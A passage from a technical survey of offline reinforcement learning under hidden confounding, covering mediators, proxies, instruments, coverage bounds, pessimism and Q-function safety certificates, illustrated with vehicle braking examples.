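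The last step of Jing and Nakahira's version needs a correction. Their formula for V averages over u′, but their printed formula for extracting Q from Q_M sets u′ equal to u and averages only over m. By the law of total probability, this brings back the logged one-step probabilities, so in the example the formula gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for action 1. The double sum given above avoids this problem. Their simulation would not have revealed the error because it starts from a Q-function that is already unbiased.

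The front-door formula requires a mediator that the hidden confounder does not affect directly. Brake-line pressure is a plausible mediator because ice does not change it. Measured deceleration also lies on the path from pedal to outcome, but it is not a valid mediator because ice changes how quickly the car slows. A wrong choice will not show up in the logs, because for a single step, any table of actions, mediator values and next states is compatible with the front-door assumptions under some hidden variable.

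### Proxies and bridge functions

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries information about w. Suppose w = 1 means ice, and a sensor, v, correctly reports whether there is ice 80% of the time. For the operator in the background section who takes action 1 one time in fifty when w = 1, the logs put the action's safety at 96.5% instead of 55%. Treating v as w and averaging the safety of action 1 over the two sensor readings gives 93%, so the sensor's errors leave nearly all the bias in place.

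A *bridge function* corrects for the errors. It assigns a number h to each sensor reading so that, for each value of w, the average of h equals the true safety of the action. For action 1 the two equations are

0.8 · h(no ice) + 0.2 · h(ice) = 1

0.2 · h(no ice) + 0.8 · h(ice) = 0.1

with the solution h(no ice) = 1.3 and h(ice) = −0.2. Neither number is a probability, and neither needs to be, since only the average matters. The sensor gives each reading half the time, so the average is 0.55, as it should be.

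The learner can't write down these equations because they contain the safety of action 1 under each value of w. A second proxy, z, yields equations that use only recorded quantities. Among the records of action 1 with a given value of z, the average of h must equal the share that stayed safe. Two values of z give two equations for the two unknowns. The argument requires that, once w is known, the sensor reading v does not depend on the action or on z, and that z is linked to the outcome only through w and the action. The equations must also have a single solution, a condition called *invertibility* for discrete variables and *completeness* for continuous ones.

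Narrow data break invertibility. The original operator never took action 1 on ice, so every record of action 1 has w = 0 and the sensor gives the same mix of readings whatever z is. The two equations are then identical, and infinitely many functions h solve them. With the one-in-fifty operator and a second sensor as accurate as the first, the equations have a single solution but are still nearly identical. The first sensor reports ice in 28% of action 1's records when the second sensor does, and in 21% when it does not. Solving for h means dividing by that small difference, which magnifies sampling error. From 10,000 visits, the estimate of 0.55 would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if the logs recorded w itself.

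A weak sensor causes similar trouble. At 55% accuracy, the bridge function takes the values 5.05 and −3.95, so ordinary sampling noise in the readings causes large swings in the estimate. At 50% accuracy, no bridge function exists.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos look for proxies in the trajectory itself. In their setting the hidden context persists, so the previous observation and the current one both carry traces of it. They chain the corrections through a product of matrices, one per step:

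W_t = P(X_t | X_t−1, u_t)⁻¹ · P(X_t, x_t−1 | X_t−2, u_t−1)

Capital letters stand for all possible values of an observation and small letters for the value in the record. Every matrix entry is a frequency that the learner can count. The inverse exists only if the current observation depends statistically on the previous one. In a ward where nearly all patients are stable, whatever their condition an hour earlier, the columns of the matrix are almost identical. With two possible observations and columns that differ by 0.05, the inverse has entries of up to about 20, which magnify sampling errors at every step.

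Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that their condition fails if the context is redrawn independently at each step, because past observations then give no information about it. The condition therefore excludes the memoryless confounders that Jing and Nakahira allow, including the one in the two-state example.

The invertibility assumption also covers a second matrix, which relates the full state (the observation together with the hidden context) to the previous observation. In the intensive-care example that Venkatesh and Malikopoulos simulate, four health states and two risk profiles make eight full states, but there are only four possible previous observations, so the matrix is eight by four and has no inverse. The same mismatch arises whenever the context can take more than one value, so the identification theorem does not apply as stated to the problem it was written for. A richer proxy,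 such as the last two observations, might fix this. Two observations have sixteen combinations, which is enough in principle, but the logs would have to cover those combinations.

A more important limitation for safety is that Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's model corrects the reward but leaves the transition probabilities as logged. The safety reward depends only on whether the final state is safe, which the learner can see, so all the bias is in the transitions. Their model would therefore still give action 1 a safety of 100% in the original example. If its assumptions held, their formula for the distribution of a reward at a given step could evaluate the final safety reward directly, but they propose it for a different use.

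### Instruments

An *instrument* is a recorded variable that changes which action the operator takes, is unrelated to w, and affects the outcome only through that action. In a hospital, the staff rota could be an instrument if patients arrive at random and some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others. Comparing shifts then shows how outcomes change when doctors prescribe the drug more often for reasons unrelated to the patients.

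Liao and colleagues express this as a bridge equation, which requires the average of h(action, state, side observation) to equal the average outcome for every value of the instruments. Their method requires completeness and instruments that are independent of the hidden variables given the state. In the discrete case, completeness requires the instruments to have at least as many joint values as the action, state and side observation have together. With five actions, 100 states and two side-observation values, the instruments need at least 1,000 joint values.

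Liao and colleagues also assume that the outcome is a function of the recorded variables plus noise. Hidden variables can shift the noise but must not change the action's effect. A steady headwind satisfies this assumption if it slows a drone by the same amount at any thrust. Ice on a road violates it, because ice makes hard braking much worse but does not affect gentle braking.

In the two-state example, the standard instrumental estimate can get the sign of an action's effect wrong. Suppose two shifts of operators both avoid action 1 when w = 1, but when w = 0 the first shift takes it 25% of the time and the second 75%. Overall, action 1 makes up 12.5% of the first shift's actions and 37.5% of the second's, and the system stays safe on 96.25% and 98.75% of visits. The estimate is the difference in safety divided by the difference in use of action 1, 0.025 / 0.25, which makes action 1 appear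 10 percentage points safer than action 0. It is actually 40 points less safe. The shifts differ only in what they do when w = 0, so comparing them gives no information about action 1 when w = 1.

The error is visible here because the bridge equation puts the safety of action 1 at 105%. With slightly different numbers, the estimate would have been a believable 98%. Instruments are therefore least trustworthy for hidden variables that lead operators to rule out an action entirely, such as a known drug allergy.

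### Combining datasets

Liao and colleagues use instruments and proxies as parts of a larger scheme for learning from several datasets, none of which matches the place where the controller will work. *Transportability* theory determines which pieces of a causal effect carry over from one setting to another. With a mediator, the effect has two pieces, and each can come from a different source:

P_target(x′ | x, do(u)) = Σ_m P₁(x′ | x, do(m), do(u)) · P₂(m | x, do(u))

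In the first dataset, the action and mediator must produce the next state as they do in the target, but how operators chose actions and how the mediator arose may differ. In the second, actions must produce the mediator as they do in the target, but almost everything else may differ.

In the braking example, suppose a workshop test shows that a new truck with worn brakes responds to a hard-braking command only 60% of the time and otherwise brakes gently. Applying the front-door formula to the old fleet's logs gives a 0.55 probability that hard braking is safe and a 0.95 probability that gentle braking is safe. Neither dataset alone contains the probability that commanding hard braking (action 1) is safe on the new truck, but combining them gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.71.

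Pooling the two datasets would lose this, because the pooled frequencies describe neither truck. Keeping them separate also loosens the coverage requirements, since records of near-failure states can come from a test track whose drivers behave nothing like the target's, provided the physics is the same. But every combination of state, action and mediator that matters must still appear in the dataset used for it.

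If w affects the mediator directly, as ice affects deceleration, the second piece is confounded too, and Liao and colleagues add a proxy bridge to correct it. As printed, their condition requires one proxy to be independent of the action and of the other proxy given the state alone. Under that condition, the bridge equation returns the uncorrected average from the second dataset. The correction works if the independence holds given the hidden variables instead, as it did for the ice sensor.

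Liao and colleagues estimate the bridge functions from finite data, form a set of functions that fit the data well enough, and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. For one-step decisions and linear functions, the policy's shortfall decreases at the usual statistical rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, but only if the causal assumptions are correct.

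### Histories in place of the hidden state

Some logs omit a cause that the operator could not see either, such as the brake temperature in the previous section's example. The operator's choices are then unconfounded, but the ordinary Bellman equation still fails because the current observation is not a complete state.

One remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, which restores the Bellman equation but requires logs that contain the histories the new policy would produce. If the operator takes the new policy's action half the time, each matching record must count twice after one step, 1,024 times after ten and about 10¹⁵ times after fifty. Researchers call this growth the *curse of horizon*.

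Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid matching whole histories. They look for a function g of the next few observations and actions whose average, for each hidden state, equals the value of the new policy from that state. This is the ice-sensor equation again, with the future record in place of the sensor. The futures in the logs come from the operator's behaviour and not the new policy's, but g uses them only as evidence about the hidden state. The recent history H plays the part of the second proxy, and the learner solves

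E[ ρ · (r + γ · g(F′)) − g(F) | H ] = 0

where ρ = π(u | x) / b(u | x), F is the record that starts at the current step and F′ the one that starts a step later. The value of the new policy is then the average of g over the beginnings of episodes.

Uehara and colleagues prove that this recovers the right value under three conditions. A solution must exist. Histories must be informative enough that no nonzero function of the hidden state averages to zero for every history. The hidden states and actions that the new policy reaches must also occur in the logs. The ratio ρ is correct only if the operator acted on recorded observations alone, so the method would not apply if a driver eased off after feeling unrecorded brake fade.

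The conditions concern unlimited data. For finite data, Zhang and Jiang (2024) showed in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that the error bound depends on how large g can become, and that natural ways of constructing g let it grow exponentially with the number of remaining steps. One construction multiplies the ratios ρ along the future, which brings back the powers of two. Another inverts the matrix that links hidden states to futures, and the inverse is very large because there are so many possible futures that each has a tiny probability. With four observations, three actions, two hidden states and ten steps to go, the relevant factor is at least 88,000 if no future is more than twice as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but a safety guarantee can only use the bound.

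Zhang and Jiang then give conditions under which the bound grows only polynomially. *Outcome coverage* requires the logged futures, meaning what happens after the current step, to distinguish hidden states in which the new policy has different values. For example, if two hidden states have values 1 and 0.1 and the futures indicate the right one 80% of the time, the outcome-coverage constant in its simplest form is 1.7. It rises to 41 if the futures are right only 55% of the time.

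*Belief coverage* concerns what happened before the current step. A *belief* is the probability of each hidden state given the history so far, and belief coverage requires the beliefs in the logs to span the average belief under the new policy. Suppose the brakes are hot in 2% of logged steps but would be hot in 20% under the new policy. If histories reveal the temperature exactly, the constant is 2.7. If they give only a signal that is right 80% of the time, the constant is 40, so the same accuracy takes about fifteen times as many episodes. If they reveal nothing, the constant is infinite. Logs from careful drivers therefore give poor belief coverage, because these drivers seldom heat the brakes and their short, uneventful histories give little evidence of when the brakes were hot.

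With both conditions in place, Zhang and Jiang bound the error by a constant times

H² · (C_outcome + 1) · √( C_belief · C_action · log(size of the function classes) / n )

where H is now the number of steps, n the number of episodes and C_action the largest value of ρ. If the coverage constants stay the same, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the number of episodes needed by sixteen. This is expensive, but doubling a ten-step episode in the history-matching approach multiplied the weights by another 1,024.

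The result applies only to policies that act on the current observation. For policies with memory, Zhang and Jiang find that coverage falls quickly as the memory grows, which they call the *curse of memory*. This is a problem when the hazard is hidden, because a good controller would remember how often it had braked.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, respond by grouping histories that lead to nearly the same belief. Two drives that both leave a 30% chance of hot brakes count as one case, even if their sequences of readings differ. The logs then have to cover each group rather than every individual history. For policies whose behaviour depends mainly on the last T steps, the worst-case coverage requirement falls from the number of full histories to the number of T-step histories. With four observations and three actions, going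 from ten steps to three reduces the number of histories from 62 billion to 1,728.

Grouping is harmless only if similar beliefs lead to similar actions and values, which Zhu and Lu assume. They acknowledge that the constants measuring this similarity can be exponentially large in the worst case, but argue that policies with such constants are usually bad. Safety rules are probably an exception. "Brake if the probability of ice exceeds 10%" requires opposite actions at beliefs of 9.9% and 10.1%, so no finite constant describes it, and a safety certificate applies a similar threshold. A designer could make the response gradual around the threshold, but the policy would then sometimes take the riskier action just above it.

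### Which conditions the logs can check

The definitions of these conditions imply the following split between what an analyst can test in the logs and what must come from elsewhere.

| Route | Testable in the logs | Needs outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Each mediator value occurs with each logged action | The action works only through the mediator, and w does not affect it directly |
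| Proxy | The matrix that links the recorded proxies is invertible | The proxies relate to the action and outcome only as assumed, and w has no more values than they can separate |
| Instrument | The instrument changes the actions, by enough and in enough ways | It is independent of w, and w does not alter the effect of the action |
| Several datasets | Each one covers the combinations it has to supply | The shared mechanism really is the same |
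| Histories | No ratio ρ is too large | The operator did not see the hidden state, and outcome and belief coverage hold |

Outcome and belief coverage belong in the last column because their definitions involve the hidden states. The logs do show how well histories predict futures. If they predict poorly, at least one of the two kinds of coverage may be weak. Good prediction does not establish either kind, because a hidden state that the operator never entered has no effect on the recorded histories or futures.

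The tests in the middle column also have limits. A two-by-two matrix can be invertible whether w has two values or twenty. An instrument with more values than there are unknowns gives a partial check on the last column, because the extra equations may contradict one another. However, their agreement proves little if every value of the instrument leaves the same veto in place.

Ordinary regressions can help an analyst choose a method. If w is memoryless and the operator responds only to x and w, earlier states and actions should not improve predictions of the next action or the next state once the current state is known. If they do, some hidden variable persists over time and the one-step Bellman equation is suspect, but past observations may serve as proxies. If they do not, past observations are useless as proxies, and the analyst needs a mediator, an instrument or a sensor that measures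 w afresh at each step.

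## How many records of rare states an estimate needs

Mediators, proxies and instruments recover the correct Q-function only as the logs grow without limit. Real logs are finite and have the fewest records of states that operators avoid. This is a problem even without hidden confounders, so we assume for now that the operator chose actions using only logged variables.

### Counting rare events

If an operator takes an action on 1% of visits to a state, 300 visits will contain three records of that action on average, but there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that they contain none. In a log with a hundred such combinations of state and action, about five will typically have no record, and the chance that every combination has at least one is below 1%.

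If an action is used n times without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because an action with that failure rate would produce no failures in n uses only 5% of the time. Thirty records without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 such records. A single failure among the n uses raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

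The driver in the background section tried a particular manoeuvre for recovering from a slide about once in 20,000 steps. To show that the manoeuvre fails at most 1% of the time, an engineer needs 300 records of it without a failure, which takes about six million steps. Even that may not be enough, because if the true failure rate is one in 200, 300 tries in a row will succeed only 22% of the time.

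### How an error near failure spreads backwards

A learner with no records of a state has to extrapolate from other states. For example, a truck approaches a sharp bend through states 3, 2, 1 and 0, numbered by the steps left before the bend. In states 3, 2 and 1 it can brake or continue to the next state. Braking avoids a crash with probability 0.98 in state 3, 0.97 in state 2 and 0.96 in state 1. In state 0 the truck can only brake, and braking avoids a crash with probability 0.3 because the tyres are close to their limit by then. A cautious operator always brakes by state 1, so the logs contain no visits to state 0.

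A straight line through the three recorded values predicts 0.95 in state 0. Suppose the learner knows from a map that going on leads to the next state. The Bellman equation then gives these safety probabilities:

| State | Brake now | Go on and brake in state 0, predicted | Go on and brake in state 0, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

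The learner made one mistake, about state 0, which the truck has never been in, and this causes an error of the same size, 0.65, in every earlier state. A discount factor of 0.9 per step would shrink the error to 0.47 in state 3, but the Bellman equation for safety over a fixed number of steps has no discount. A controller that saves time wherever the predicted safety is at least 90% will keep going in every state. Testing the predictions on held-out logs will not reveal the mistake, because those logs have no visits to state 0 either.

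If an action leads to the near-failure state only some of the time, the error in its predicted safety shrinks in proportion to that probability. Suppose the road usually clears, so going on brings the truck to state 0 one time in five and is otherwise safe. The predicted safety is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 and the true safety is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, a difference of 0.13. Over a route with ten such bends, the predicted safety is 0.90 and the true safety is 0.22.

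### The concentrability coefficient

The same reasoning works for any policy. The *one-step error* of a learned Q-function is the difference between its value for a state and action and the value that one exact step of the Bellman equation would give. The error in a policy's predicted value is the average one-step error over the states and actions the policy visits at each step, summed over the episode. In the truck example, the one-step error is 0.65 in state 0 and zero elsewhere, so the predicted value is off by 0.65 times the probability of reaching state 0.

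The new policy's visits determine how much each error matters, but the learner can reduce errors only where the logs contain records. The *concentrability coefficient* measures the mismatch:

C = max over x and u of d_new(x, u) / d_logged(x, u)

Here d_new(x, u) is the share of the new policy's steps that take action u in state x, d_logged(x, u) is the same share in the logs, and x includes the number of steps left. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, credit the coefficient to Rémi Munos's 2003 work. If one-step errors average e in size over the logs, they average at most C · e over the new policy's visits, and the error in an H-step prediction is at most H · C · e. Regressions usually control the average squared error instead, in which case the root-mean-square error over the new policy's visits is at most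 √C times that over the logs.

Suppose the operator is in a near-failure state on one step in 1,000 and the new policy is in it on one step in ten, so that C is 100. An error of 0.65 in that state adds only 0.00065 to the average error over the logs, but 0.065 to the average over the new policy's steps. 100,000 logged steps contain as many visits to that state as 1,000 steps of the new policy would.

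In the truck example, C is infinite because the new policy visits state 0 and the operator never did. When C is infinite, consistent improvement on the logged policy is impossible without further assumptions, as Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated confidence.

### Linear extrapolation and its cost

The straight line failed for the truck because the true curve drops sharply in state 0, but Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that extrapolation can fail even when the linear model is exactly right. In their setting, the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the logs cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Even so, they construct a system where any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate any policy's value to within a constant error.

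At each step, their system has d/2 ordinary states, which the logs cover evenly, and one special state, which the logs omit. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's features make its value √(d/2) times that of an ordinary state. This value determines the values of ordinary states one step earlier, so each step back multiplies any error by √(d/2).

With eight features, the factor is 2 per step, or 1,024 over ten steps. Only the rewards recorded at the last step are informative, and each is +1 or −1 with equal or nearly equal probability. The policy's value is 1 if these rewards average 1/1,024 and 0 if they average 0. Telling these averages apart takes on the order of a million records for ten steps and about a trillion for twenty.

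Wang and colleagues also give two conditions that prevent this growth. The first is that the logs resemble what the new policy would do. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to a product of mismatch factors, one per step, so a factor of 1.5 at each of ten steps multiplies the bound by about 58. The second condition is *policy completeness*, which requires that an exact Bellman step turn any weighted sum of the features into another weighted sum of them. A table with a separate entry for each state and action always meets this condition, but it cannot extrapolate, so an entry without records stays empty.

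These are worst cases, and Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that constructions of this kind have a weakness. They use small systems, which would be easy if every state and action were sampled equally often. Xiao, Lee and colleagues also report a later theorem by Zanette (2021) that partly addresses this weakness. For some systems with linear Q-functions, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the designer can choose which states and actions to sample.

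### Passive logging without extrapolation

Xiao and colleagues ask how much data a learner needs when the states are few enough for a table and an engineer may choose the logging policy, provided the choice comes before any data. They proved that with S states, A actions and H steps, finding a policy within ε of the best one can take on the order of

A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

episodes, whatever the logging policy. Their hard case adapts a combination lock, in which the reward comes only after the right action in every state along a chain. With four actions and ten steps, an operator who acts at random opens the lock about once in a million episodes. A learner that could experiment would need far fewer, because once it had found the first correct action it could repeat it and work on the next.

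Acting uniformly at random is the best logging policy here, but real operators are far from uniform. For them, Xiao and colleagues replace each factor A in the bound with one over the probability of the operator's rarest action in that state. If recovery from a slide takes three particular actions in a row and the operator takes each 1% of the time, the product is 100³, so one slide in a million contains the whole recovery.

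Xiao and colleagues proved that the exponential bound still applies when the operator's policy is already within 2ε of the best and the learner only has to halve that shortfall. An expert's logs are therefore not necessarily a better starting point.

The bound is nearly tight for uniform logging, since counting transitions and then planning needs only polynomially more episodes. Xiao and colleagues also note that the problem is tractable if either the number of states or the horizon is small. Their result therefore doesn't rule out learning a controller that looks three steps ahead.

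Other theorems give bounds that look much milder. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Yin and co-authors that about H³ / (d_min · ε²) episodes are enough, where d_min is the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state and action. Later work removed two of the three factors of H for systems whose transitions are the same at every step and whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, as the reward for staying safe does. Halving d_min doubles the number of episodes in these bounds. The two kinds of result are compatible because d_min can itself be exponentially small, as it is in the lock, where the logging policy reaches the last state that rarely.

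### When old logs stop helping live learning

A fleet owner might accept gaps in the logs and let the controller collect the missing data on the road. Zhang and Sinclair (2026) analysed how much the logs still help in that case in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*. Their learner receives M logged episodes, possibly from a slightly different environment, and then runs K live episodes. The transition probabilities are weighted sums of known components with unknown weights. A coverage number τ measures how much information the average logged episode provides about the combination of weights that the logs cover worst.

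Zhang and Sinclair bound the learner's *regret*, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. The bound is the smaller of two quantities, one for live data alone and one for live and logged data together, so bad logs do not weaken the guarantee. For the logs to slow the growth of regret, M · τ must be at least about H³K. In their illustration, with K = 1,000 live episodes of H = 3 steps, M = 150 billion logged episodes are too few whenever τ is below about 10⁻⁷, even if the environment has not changed. If the logs contain no information about some combination of weights, they stop helping once there are enough live episodes.

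This evidence is weaker than an impossibility theorem, because the condition comes from an upper bound for one algorithm, and Zhang and Sinclair's nearly matching lower bound is for well-covered logs. Another method might learn more from poorly covered logs. The condition is still a problem for safety, because the live episodes that supply the missing information would have to pass through the near-failure states that offline learning was meant to avoid.

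### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

A learner that cannot collect more data can still avoid relying on estimates based on few records. Suppose a log contains one action with 1,000 records and a safety rate of 95%, and twenty others with two records each and a true safety rate of 50%. The probability that at least one of the twenty appears perfectly safe in the log is 99.7%, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will almost always pick one of them. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect "spurious correlation", meaning a chance link between sampling errors and the choice of policy, not a hidden cause.

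*Pessimistic value iteration* works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the Q-function from the logs, subtracts a penalty Γ(x, u), clips the result to the range of possible values, and chooses the action with the highest score. If the penalty is one over the square root of the number of records, the well-tested action scores 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92, while an action that succeeded in both of its two records scores 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

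The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the sampling error of the one-step estimate for every state and action at once. Jin and colleagues proved that the learned policy then satisfies

V_best − V_learned ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_best[ Γ_h(x_h, u_h) ]

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy visits. Penalties elsewhere do not appear in the bound. The logs therefore need to cover only the best policy, a condition known as *single-policy coverage*, and the learner does not have to know in advance which policy that is. For linear systems with such coverage, the shortfall decreases in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues also showed that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their result is consistent with the combination lock, where a random operator hardly ever follows the best policy.

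This helps when the logs come from careful operators. With a table and 2,500 records of braking in each recorded state, braking in state 1 scores 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94. State 0 has no records, so it scores zero, and so does continuing from state 1. The controller therefore correctly brakes in state 1.

The protection weakens if the learner fits a straight line again. For linear models, Jin and colleagues' penalty is β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where φ lists the features of the state and action, Λ summarises the features in the logs and β is a scale factor. With the same records, β = 1, and distance and a constant as the only features, the penalty is 0.018 in state 1 and 0.031 in state 0. The score in state 0 is thus 0.92, and the controller that requires 90% continues. A larger β, such as the one in the proof, would stop it for a time, but the penalty still shrinks towards zero as records of *other* states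 accumulate. The theorem does not cover this case because the truck's true safety is not linear in distance, although nothing in the logs contradicts the straight line.

Single-policy coverage also fails if even the best policy sometimes enters near-failure states. For example, a gust or a patch of oil can put a careful driver into a slide. If the logs contain no recoveries from slides, a pessimistic tabular method scores every manoeuvre zero, so the scores give no basis for choosing among them.

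### Why record counts do not reveal latent coverage

Jin and colleagues assume that the data are *compliant*, which means that the next state in the logs follows the recorded state and action with the same probabilities as in the system of interest. They describe the assumption as minimal, and it does let the operator choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as the choice carries no extra information about the next state. That condition fails when the operator sees a hidden confounder, because the choice of action then carries information about the next state that the recorded state does not.

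If the confounder is memoryless and the operator's habits do not change, the logs are compliant with a different system, whose transition probabilities are the logged ones and in which action 1 never fails. The theorem then holds for that system, so pessimistic value iteration finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it.

In the two-state example that follows from Jing and Nakahira's probabilities, 10,000 visits to the safe state yield about 2,500 records of action 1 and 7,500 of action 0. A penalty of one over the square root of the count gives these scores at different log lengths:

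| Visits | Score of action 1 | Score of action 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.900 | 0.909 | action 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.937 | 0.930 | action 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.980 | 0.955 | action 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.966 | action 1 |
| *true safety* | *0.55* | *0.95* | *action 0* |

With 400 visits, the learner correctly chooses action 0 because the penalty for the rarer action outweighs its false advantage. From about 640 visits onwards it chooses the wrong action, and more data increases its confidence in that choice. A larger penalty only delays the switch. Multiplying the penalty by four would make the learner choose action 0 again at 10,000 visits, but at a million visits the multiplier would have to be about 40.

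The concentrability coefficient misses the problem for the same reason. Take a new policy that always chooses action 1, and compute the coefficient for one visit to the safe state, first from the recorded variables and then with w included:

| How often the operator takes action 1 | C from recorded variables | C with w included |
|---|---|---|
| 50% when w = 0, never when w = 1 | 4 | infinite |
| 50% when w = 0, 2% when w = 1 | 3.8 | 50 |
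| 25% whatever w is | 4 | 4 |

The operators in the top and bottom rows can produce identical logs, as the two systems in the background section did, so an analyst cannot distinguish adequate latent coverage from none using record counts alone. This is true even when the coefficient is 4, which would normally be reassuring because it means the logs are as informative as a quarter as many records from the new policy.

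Zhang and Sinclair's method for logs from a different environment may not correct confounded logs, although these also have the wrong transition probabilities. The method requires a known upper limit on the distance between the two sets of weights. In the two-state example, with one weight per transition probability, that distance is about 0.64, but an engineer who knew that the truck and the road were unchanged would naturally set the limit to zero.

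In near-failure states, scarce records and a hidden confounder can together produce misleading estimates. Suppose a recovery manoeuvre works 95% of the time when the tyres have some grip and 5% of the time when they have none, and the two cases are equally common. The driver can feel the grip and tries the manoeuvre only when there is some. A controller that cannot sense grip would fail in 50% of its attempts. With probability 0.77, the driver's first five records are all successes. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 45%, so even this wide interval excludes the controller's true failure rate.

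A penalty that protects against such a driver has to depend on how often the operator took a different action in the same state, and it must not shrink as the logs grow. The lower limit in the causal Bellman equation meets both conditions, but the resulting interval is wide, and more records would hardly narrow it.

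## What the safety proofs assume about the Q-function

A safety certificate takes a Q-function as input. Jing and Nakahira prove their theorems for the true Q-function of a controller that cannot observe w. In practice, the input is an estimate from narrow logs, and a hidden confounder may still bias that estimate.

### How the certificate works

The certificate operates between a controller and the machine. At each step, the controller proposes an action, and the certificate replaces it with the closest action that passes a test. This is meant to keep the machine out of states where it has not yet failed but no action can prevent a failure, such as when a car is too close to a stopped bus to brake in time.

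The test compares each action with a *reference policy* π, which the designer chooses. This policy need not be skilful, and in Jing and Nakahira's simulation it picks actions at random. As in the background section, V(x, k) is the probability that π keeps the system safe for k more steps, and Q(x, k, u) is the same probability when the first action is u.

The proof makes unsafe states absorbing by using an imaginary copy of the system that freezes at the first violation. If a car breaks a speed limit, its copy stays in that state for the rest of the episode, even though the real car could slow down again. The probability that the copy ends in a safe state therefore equals the probability that the real system was safe throughout. Under the reference policy, this probability is V. The copy requires no new data, because an algorithm can overwrite everything after the first violation in each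 logged episode.

An action is acceptable if it does not lower the expected value of V:

Σ_x′ P_interventional(x′ | x, u) · V(x′, k − 1) ≥ V(x, k)

The controller does not know the interventional probabilities, but by the Bellman equation the left side is Q(x, k, u) and the right side is the reference policy's average Q-value. The test is therefore

Q(x, k, u) ≥ Σ_u′ π(u′ | x) · Q(x, k, u′)

An action passes if taking it once and then following the reference policy is at least as safe as following the reference policy straight away.

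Let ε be the risk that the designer will tolerate over an episode of H steps, and suppose the reference policy has more than a 1 − ε chance of staying safe from the starting state. V then starts above 1 − ε. No passing action lowers its expected value, so by induction its average over all the ways the episode could go is still above 1 − ε at the last step. There V is 1 if the system stayed safe and 0 if it did not, so the average is the probability that the controller kept the system safe. (The theorem as Jing and Nakahira state it is weaker. At time t it counts only the steps from t onwards, so at the end of the episode it covers only the final state. Their proof uses the frozen copy and gives the stronger result.)

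The tolerance ε matters only at the start. If the reference policy is 99% safe, the certificate requires the controller to be 99% safe too, even if the designer would accept 80%. The guarantee is also an average over episodes. If half of all episodes reach a state where V is 1 and half reach one where V is 0.6, the average is 0.8, but episodes in the second half have a 40% risk of failure.

The proof makes two further assumptions about w. First, w must be memoryless, because otherwise the value of V at the next step depends on more than the current state and action. An unrecorded brake temperature would break the induction in this way. Second, the controller that proposes actions must not see w, which rules out some driver-assistance systems. In the two-state example, the operator uses action 1 only when w = 0, where it never fails. A certificate with the true Q-values and a reference policy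 that picks actions at random would block action 1 even then, and safety per step would fall from 97.5% to 95%.

### Some action always passes

Jing and Nakahira note that an earlier method based on a safety Q-function had to assume that some action could always bring the system back to safety. They prove instead that at least one action always passes their test. The action with the highest Q-value passes because that value is at least as large as any weighted average of the Q-values.

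This argument does not depend on safety, the system or the logs, so it would hold even for a table of random numbers. As a result, the certificate always returns an action and gives no warning when the logs contain too little information to choose one. Jing and Nakahira do not discuss this consequence. If a state has no records and the learner has left every entry at zero, each action's value equals the average, so every action passes and the certificate does not restrict the controller. The same happens if every entry is 1, or if every action in that state really is equally hopeless.

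*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a related problem in safety filters built on learned world models. These filters can confidently classify risky situations as safe when the situations are unlike the training data.

A wrong Q-function can also reverse the certificate's decisions. Take the two-state example with a one-step episode and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time:

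| Source of the Q-values | Action 1 | Action 0 | Average | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected logs | 1 | 0.967 | 0.983 | action 1 only |
| True probabilities | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | action 0 only |

With uncorrected logs, the controller would be safer without the certificate. If the controller proposes action 0, which is 95% safe, the certificate replaces it with action 1, which is 55% safe.

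The check on the starting state does not catch this mistake. Estimated from the logs, the reference policy's safety over ten steps is 0.983^10, or about 0.85, which is enough for ε = 0.2. The certificate then selects action 1 at every step, and the true chance of staying safe is 0.003. With the true Q-values, the reference policy's safety would be 0.75^10, or about 0.06, so the check would fail and the designer would know to look for a better reference policy.

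A deterministic reference policy offers some protection against errors in the Q-function. The average in the test is then the Q-value of the policy's own action, so that action passes however wrong the estimates are, and the certificate never overrides a controller that follows the reference policy. But worse actions can still pass. If the reference policy always takes action 0, action 1 also passes when the Q-values are estimated from the uncorrected logs.

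### How much error the guarantee can absorb

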